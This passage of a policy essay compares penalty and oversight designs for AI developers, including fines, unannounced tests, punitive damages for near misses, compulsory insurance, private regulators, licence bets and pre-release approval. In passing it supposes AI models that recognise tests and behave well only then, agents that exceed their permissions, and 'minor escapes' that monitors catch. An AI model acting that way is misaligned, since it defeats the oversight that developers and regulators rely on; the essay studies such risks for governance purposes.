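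Thorough public reviews of whether developers obey California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice are scarce. The closest substitute is a study by Stelling and colleagues, who compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

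Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A company that keeps developing a model after it passes a dangerous threshold breaks its promise if it said it would pause, but not if it said only that it would consider pausing and did consider it.

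According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Yet all but xAI also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Reviewers objected that some of the new terms depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that this voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

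Fuller documents with weaker promises come closest to box-ticking in this evidence. The threat of a fine for broken promises may have contributed, but many vague phrases were there before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a pause would cost a company far more than a $1 million fine. Stelling and colleagues also scored what the documents promise, not what the companies do, and a firm with a vague framework could have strict private rules.

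Companies that signed the Code of Practice disclosed slightly more than others in the index by Wan and colleagues, mainly about how people may use their models. The Code may not have caused this difference, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### What business customers will pay for

Developers have a reason to work on some kinds of behaviour even without fines, because businesses that use a language model will pay more for a safer one. In Tsoy's model, the developer chooses its safety training before it negotiates fees with several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. Each business can then add its own training.

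Suppose each safety example costs a travel agency €10, and its expected accident losses are €10 million divided by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, it expects to lose €10,000, and one more would save almost exactly the €10 it costs, so the agency stops there. If a new fine made accidents four times as expensive, the agency would double its examples to 2,000.

The supplier's examples suit the agency's work less well than the agency's own examples do. Suppose 250,000 of the supplier's examples are as useful as 500 of the agency's. The agency then adds only 500 of its own, and the total stays at the equivalent of 1,000. If the supplier provides the equivalent of 800, the agency adds 200. Until the supplier provides more than the equivalent of 1,000, the agency saves money but its chatbot is no safer.

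The supplier's work can serve every firm at once, so the supplier has a reason to invest more as the number of firms grows. The firms tend to do more safety training than would maximise their joint profits, because each wants lower accident costs than its competitors. Fierce competition can also reduce total safety spending by lowering firms' profits.

Tsoy's model therefore predicts that developers will work on preventing errors that cost business customers money, but it leaves out catastrophes and so doesn't predict work on preventing them. More safety data can plausibly make rude replies or bad legal advice steadily rarer, but developers cannot collect thousands of examples of a disaster that has never happened.

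Customers would also pay little to prevent such a disaster. Suppose a safer model would save a travel agency €50,000 a year in disputes and remove a one-in-a-million annual chance of an attack that does €1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected harm from the attack is €1 million a year, twenty times the cost of the disputes. The agency would pay up to €50,000 a year for the safer model and almost nothing extra to prevent the attack.

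Tsoy did not test these predictions on real companies, and the analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement. The low grades for existential safety fit the theory, but companies could also get low grades if every customer cared about catastrophes and nobody knew how to prevent them.

### Explanations other than fines

Almost all the evidence on developers comes from before the AI Office could fine anyone. Wan and colleagues scored companies in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the fining power began. Until then, developers could have responded to AI Act fines only by anticipating them. These studies are therefore better read as a baseline for comparison with later behaviour.

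Copyright and data-protection penalties already applied, so developers faced heavier financial threats over data than over most behaviour. Legal pressure over behaviour has since grown through lawsuits that don't require an AI-specific fine. The Future of Life Institute describes a rising number of wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots, and Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to minors.

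Competition explains the weaker pause pledges more directly than data fines do. If a two-month delay would cost a developer €500 million in sales, mostly to competitors that did not wait, the developer has a strong reason not to delay, with or without data fines. Keeping good records rarely delays a release that long. Competition can therefore lead developers to neglect expensive safeguards while still keeping good records, and an observer might wrongly blame data fines for the neglect.

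Differences in data disclosure may partly depend on who a developer's customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) calculates that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on questions about data, computing and other inputs. Business buyers may want assurance that they will not inherit a copyright dispute. But Amazon, one of the four, earned points on only 2 of the 17 data questions, so selling to businesses does not guarantee openness.

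Concern for reputation seems to keep AI developers from scoring very badly on transparency without leading them to score well. Five of the largest developers, including Google and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. Only 30% of the developers they approached agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

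Founders and managers also have different beliefs about the dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI are all American companies subject to similar laws, yet their overall grades range from C+ to F. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last, and reviewers said its leaders play down the risks of advanced AI. Differences in penalties can hardly explain such large gaps between companies. The structure of penalties could still make every company somewhat less careful than it would otherwise be, but comparing companies with each other cannot show this. Beliefs also have limited influence, since Anthropic ranked first but still weakened its pause pledge.

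Finally, dangerous behaviour may be hard to prevent. Stelling and colleagues partly tested this explanation. For each part of a framework, they calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with competitors' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibility | 20% | 75% |
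| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Even the best practices score poorly on analysing risks, which suggests that part of the problem is technical. But the gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy methods from banks and airlines. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Developers can appoint an auditor or name the person who can stop a release without a scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty cannot explain all the low scores.

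### Missing budgets

To test whether data duties displace safety work, researchers would need to know how much money, computing power and staff time each receives. Developers rarely publish these figures, which is why the Future of Life Institute could not assess spending on the security of model weights. A company's promise to give a safety team a share of its resources is a poor substitute, because the company can later disband the team, as OpenAI did.

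Only IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues what their flagship models had cost to build. IBM put its total at about $10 million:

- $4 million for data processing
- $2 million for experiments with the training settings
- $2 million for the final run of the main training stage
- $2 million for further training and related experiments

IBM appears to have spent twice as much on data as on further training, the stage in which developers usually shape a model's behaviour. We cannot tell from these figures how much it spent on proving where its data came from or on preventing dangerous behaviour, because much data processing serves to make a model more capable, and further training teaches it to be useful as well as safe. We also cannot tell what IBM would have spent if the law had been different.

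## Penalty designs for risks that are hard to measure

Testers cannot accurately measure rare misconduct by an AI model, and a company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Eight designs could ease one or both problems. Some adjust the fines, some charge developers before a disaster or have an outsider judge the risk, and others keep unsafe models off the market.

### Heavier fines for harmful behaviour

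In the two-task example, a unit of data effort saved the firm an expected 10 in fines, while a unit of behaviour effort saved only 6. Raising the behaviour fine from 60 to 100 would make the two incentives equal, as would keeping the fine at 60 and raising detection from 10% to about 17%.

If the tasks compete as before (*k* = 0.5), either change leads the firm to put 6.67 units of effort into each task. The net benefit to society rises from 61 to 93. This recovers three-quarters of the benefit lost under the original fines, compared with only a quarter from lowering the data fine.

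Better detection has two advantages over a heavier fine. It still works on a firm that could pay 60 but not 100. It also gives the firm less reason to hide breaches. Cutting its chance of being caught by one percentage point saves the firm an average of 1 per breach when the fine is 100, and only 0.6 when the fine is 60. But detection costs the authority money, whereas legislators can raise a ceiling for almost nothing. Raising the AI Act's 3% ceiling in the same proportion as a rise from 60 to 100 would take it to 5% of turnover.

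Heavier fines also make testing errors more expensive for compliant developers. In the earlier example, a 500-task test wrongly failed 21% of compliant models. A careful developer would therefore expect to lose 12.6 if the fine is 60 and 21 if it is 100, so it may withdraw a useful product. Legislators could reserve the heaviest fines for missing safeguards and failures that anyone can reproduce, but that would not improve deterrence of rare misconduct.

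### Lighter fines for paperwork

The multitask model is a reason to lower the fine for whatever the authority can easily check. In the example, lowering the data fine from 20 to 12 reduces the harm prevented from 112 to 96, and society gains only because the firm's costs fall by more, from 51 to 24. Someone who cared about harm but not compliance costs would keep the higher fine.

Lighter data fines can also weaken enforcement against behaviour breaches if they lead firms to keep worse records. When an agent attacks another company, investigators need to know which model was running, who had tested it and what they found. If worse records reduce the detection rate for behaviour breaches from 10% to 6%, the reform backfires, because the firm puts only 0.8 units of effort into behaviour, compared with 1.33 under the heavier data fine.

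Legislators could avoid much of this loss by keeping heavy fines for missing test results and activity logs, and lowering fines for missing documents that no investigator would use. The EU has in effect tried this temporarily by postponing its data rules for high-risk systems, but outsiders cannot tell whether firms shifted any effort to model behaviour.

### Tests without warning

Some American counties had cleaner air on monitoring days, and Volkswagen's software recognised the official test and cut emissions during it. Unannounced inspections remove the advantage of knowing when a check will happen. A developer that switches off an expensive safeguard on half of all days can keep it on for four announced inspections a year and never be caught, but four inspections on random days would have a 94% chance of catching it at least once.

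A surprise test needs questions the developer hasn't seen, as well as an unannounced date. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to assemble at least 500 questions a model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The standard shows that a regulator can set numerical limits on a model's behaviour, but a developer that assembles its own questions can also train its model on them.

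Even during an unannounced inspection, a model may detect clues that a task is artificial. Records of real use avoid this problem because nobody was testing the model when it acted. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could check random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, and a regulator could sample the actions of AI agents in a similar way. Customers may object to officials reading their files, so the regulator could run its software on the developer's computers and take away only totals and suspicious cases.

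Random sampling would still miss rare failures. If an agent exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 5,000 tasks has only a 39% chance of including at least one example.

### Damages for near misses

People harmed by AI in the United States can already sue for compensation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls this system, tort liability, the country's default way of governing frontier AI. But the prospect of paying compensation cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, the court should also charge it for the risk that the harm could have been much worse.

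Courts would impose the extra charge as punitive damages, on top of the victim's compensation. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains how a jury would determine the amount of risk to charge for. The jury would estimate the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected from the developer's conduct, given the information the developer had or should have had.

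In the earlier example, a developer saved €100 million by leaving out a safeguard. Leaving it out created an expected harm of €1 billion and a 20% chance of a minor escape. A court would have to award €5 billion after an escape for the developer to expect to pay the full €1 billion. A developer worth €2 billion could not pay that, but a 20% chance of losing everything costs it €400 million on average. That is more than the €100 million it would save, so it installs the safeguard.

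The proposal requires large changes to American law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, explains that victims must now prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that refraining from building the system does not count. Weil would replace this with strict liability for some AI harms. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that did not happen. Weil therefore thinks legislators are more likely than judges to adopt the scheme.

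In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also doubts that courts could find small harms that reliably indicate uninsurable risks, or that such an indirect signal would show developers what to change.

A reader of Weil's summary raised a more troubling problem. Developers might prevent the small incidents and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. Suppose a €20 million monitor stops minor escapes but does nothing about the larger risk. The developer will buy the monitor instead of the €100 million safeguard, and the public will also lose the warning that minor escapes would have given. Weil replies that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective measures against the small harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. That removes the reward for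 buying the monitor, but in this example it also leaves the developer with little reason to buy the safeguard. Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly if near misses are rare, or if a developer's managers expect them to be.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to inspect the developer beforehand, and the developer pays premiums even in years without an accident. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a developer takes less care once somebody else bears the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which did not fund the research.

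Evidence from pollution suggests that insurance's effect on how careful firms are depends on the type of risk. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful or helped only slightly, whereas insurance against disasters such as oil spills seemed to make them more careful. Trout therefore prefers a narrow, deep insurance mandate to a broad, shallow one.

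| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but not a subsidiary that insures only its parent |

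Trout expects that under the shallow mandate, insurers would compete for customers, charge too little and wait for claims to come in before learning about the risk. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would do little to change their behaviour.

Insurers may refuse to sell the cover that the deep mandate requires. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for limits much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force the insurance industry into a joint pool if the developers did not.

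The American nuclear industry offers a precedent. Utilities would not build plants without affordable insurance, so a 1957 law made cover compulsory, and insurers formed a pool to provide it. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium to what the inspectors find. Because it is the only seller of some of the compulsory cover, it keeps the benefit of its safety work. In a competitive market, a rival could lure away a customer that an insurer had just made safer.

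Critics doubt that insurers can judge which AI developer is more dangerous. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but says an insurer can refuse to cover developers that lack certain protections, much as cyber insurers require customers to use more than a password. It can also base premiums on the scale of a developer's business, which would at least discourage developers from deploying risky models too widely. Insurers have been fairly good at pricing dangers they knew about, including nuclear accidents and, in life insurance, pandemics. They failed badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and long business closures during COVID-19.

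Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive. Trout nevertheless thinks strict liability suits compulsory insurance better than negligence does, because under negligence an insurer can save money by keeping the industry's accepted standards low.

The policy limit brings back part of the judgment-proof problem. If a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay only $2 million. Trout thinks that above some high level of damage, more coverage would hardly change how much anyone spends on safety. In an earlier paper, Trout proposes that the government insure the remainder and charge developers according to their risk.

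### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments may also lack the skills to inspect frontier models. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the results they want and license private companies to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, which could write rules, inspect and collect fines. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, and any that missed the government's targets could lose its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, which would itself have to hire a regulator.

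In one of their examples, which concerns biological weapons, an expert panel would license testing companies whose methods give "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make listed toxins. The testers would try to break the model's safeguards, and the panel would raise its requirements as it learned more.

A private regulator that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, as factory auditors in Gujarat did. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and no liability for their errors. Hadfield and Clark respond that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and that competitors might expose a regulator that cheats. They acknowledge that the scheme cannot create political will, and that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market for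 regulators. Frontier AI may be close to having that few developers.

Governments could also pay regulators, but the method of payment matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two methods. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for catching an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. In the model, developers first see whether a regulator has invested in good detection tools and then decide how to behave.

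The table shows the regulator's profit if good tools cost 1, the government pays 1.2, and the regulator catches 60% of unsafe developers with the tools and none without them.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

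Bounties fail for the reason shown in the last row. When the regulator has good tools, developers behave safely for fear of being caught, so the regulator earns no bounties. It then stops investing in the tools, and developers become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive pays the regulator for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch. Larger payments protect the public better, but they also encourage strict regulation where the risk is low, which slows developers for little benefit.

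This model assumes that the government always discovers the failures that a regulator without good tools misses. If the government discovered only a share *m* of them, the regulator would keep its payment the rest of the time, and good tools would be worth buying only if the payment exceeded 1/*m* times their cost. A government that found one missed failure in ten would have to pay more than ten times the cost of the tools. Private regulators therefore reduce the government's need for technical skill but do not remove it.

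### Making unsafe providers stay away

A developer usually knows more about its model than any inspector does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes using that knowledge by making the developer bet on its model. The developer pays a fee to enter the market, and the revenue its licence allows then depends on how the model performs in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that a developer with an unsafe model expects to lose money and does not apply.

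Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of safety tests. The fee is 15, and the licence starts with a value of 15. Each pass multiplies the value by 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1.

| True pass rate | Average change per test | Expected licence value after 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | × 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 90% | × 1.00 | 15 |
| 99% | × 1.09 | 84 |

The developer with an 80% pass rate expects to lose most of its fee, so it stays out. The regulator does not need to know the pass rate, because the developer makes this decision using its own estimate.

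An ordinary pass mark does not always deter unsafe developers from applying. If a licence is worth 250 and the application fee is 15, an unsafe developer gains on average from applying whenever the test passes more than 6% (15/250) of unsafe models.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if no mixture of unacceptable models counts as acceptable (mathematically, the set of forbidden results must be closed and convex). Suppose a law forbids hiring software to favour either men or women. A developer with one model that favours men and another that favours women could switch between them at random, and the average would look fair. A licence based on average results could not exclude this developer without also excluding fair models, so the regulator would have to define the requirement differently.

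The evidence so far is modest. In one experiment, models had to tell landbirds from waterbirds without relying on the background, which was a shortcut because 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appeared over water. A model trained to avoid this shortcut increased its licence from a fee of 15 to the maximum of 250, while an ordinary model did not recover its fee. The other experiments used simulated data.

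The scheme would be very slow for rare dangers. If the law allowed one failure in a million, each pass could raise the licence's value by only about a millionth, and a flawless model would need some 2.8 million tests to raise it from 15 to 250. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could win the bet and still be dangerous. The scheme depends less on the developer's wealth, because the developer pays its fee before anyone is hurt.

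### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer may not release a model until it has convinced the authority that the model is safe enough. Not knowing the model's risks makes approval harder to get, so the developer has a reason to look for dangers it might otherwise prefer not to know about. The system still needs a penalty for releasing a model without approval, but anyone can see that a model is on sale, so detection is almost certain and the fine need not be enormous.

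Scholars disagree about whether liability or administrative regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until administrative regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that developers impose on other people. Yet Weil's plan also includes a form of private approval, because a developer could not train or deploy an advanced system until an insurer agreed to cover it.

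An authority that cannot measure dangerous behaviour may approve whatever it receives. American aviation regulators relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, and Hadfield and Clark describe the official oversight as grossly underfunded. Developers could also apply repeatedly. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, a developer that submits 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A fee for each application would discourage this. If the fee is 15 and a licence is worth 250, submitting an unsafe model brings in 12.5 on average, which is less than the fee.

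A cautious authority may instead keep useful models from the public. Suppose a six-month review delays a model that would bring users €50 million a month in benefits. The delay costs them €300 million, so the review is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.03 percentage points, but nobody can measure a change that small. The authority could base its decision on what it can verify, such as whether the developer can shut the model down quickly, and allow a small release before a general one.

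The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so to prevent a similar incident, the law would have to require developers to get permission before running dangerous tests.

### When measurement or money runs out

| Design | If behaviour stays hard to measure | If the developer cannot pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier behaviour fines | Weak, because many fines hit the wrong developer | Weak once the fine exceeds what the developer owns |
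| Lighter paperwork fines | Useful if the developer has another reason to work on behaviour | Little help, because they add no reason to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unannounced tests | Useful against preparation for inspections, weak against rare failures | Useful if they lead to repairs or affordable fines |
| Damages for near misses | Useful if small incidents happen and become public | Useful if those incidents are much likelier than the catastrophe |
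| Narrow, deep insurance | Partly useful, because insurers can insist on safeguards | Useful up to the policy limit |
| Licensed private regulators | Useful only if the government can find what they miss | Useful, because they act before the harm |
| Entry fees and bets | Weak, because the bet depends on test results | Useful, because the developer pays in advance |
| Approval before release | Useful if approval depends on safeguards that officials can verify | Useful, because it does not depend on later payment |
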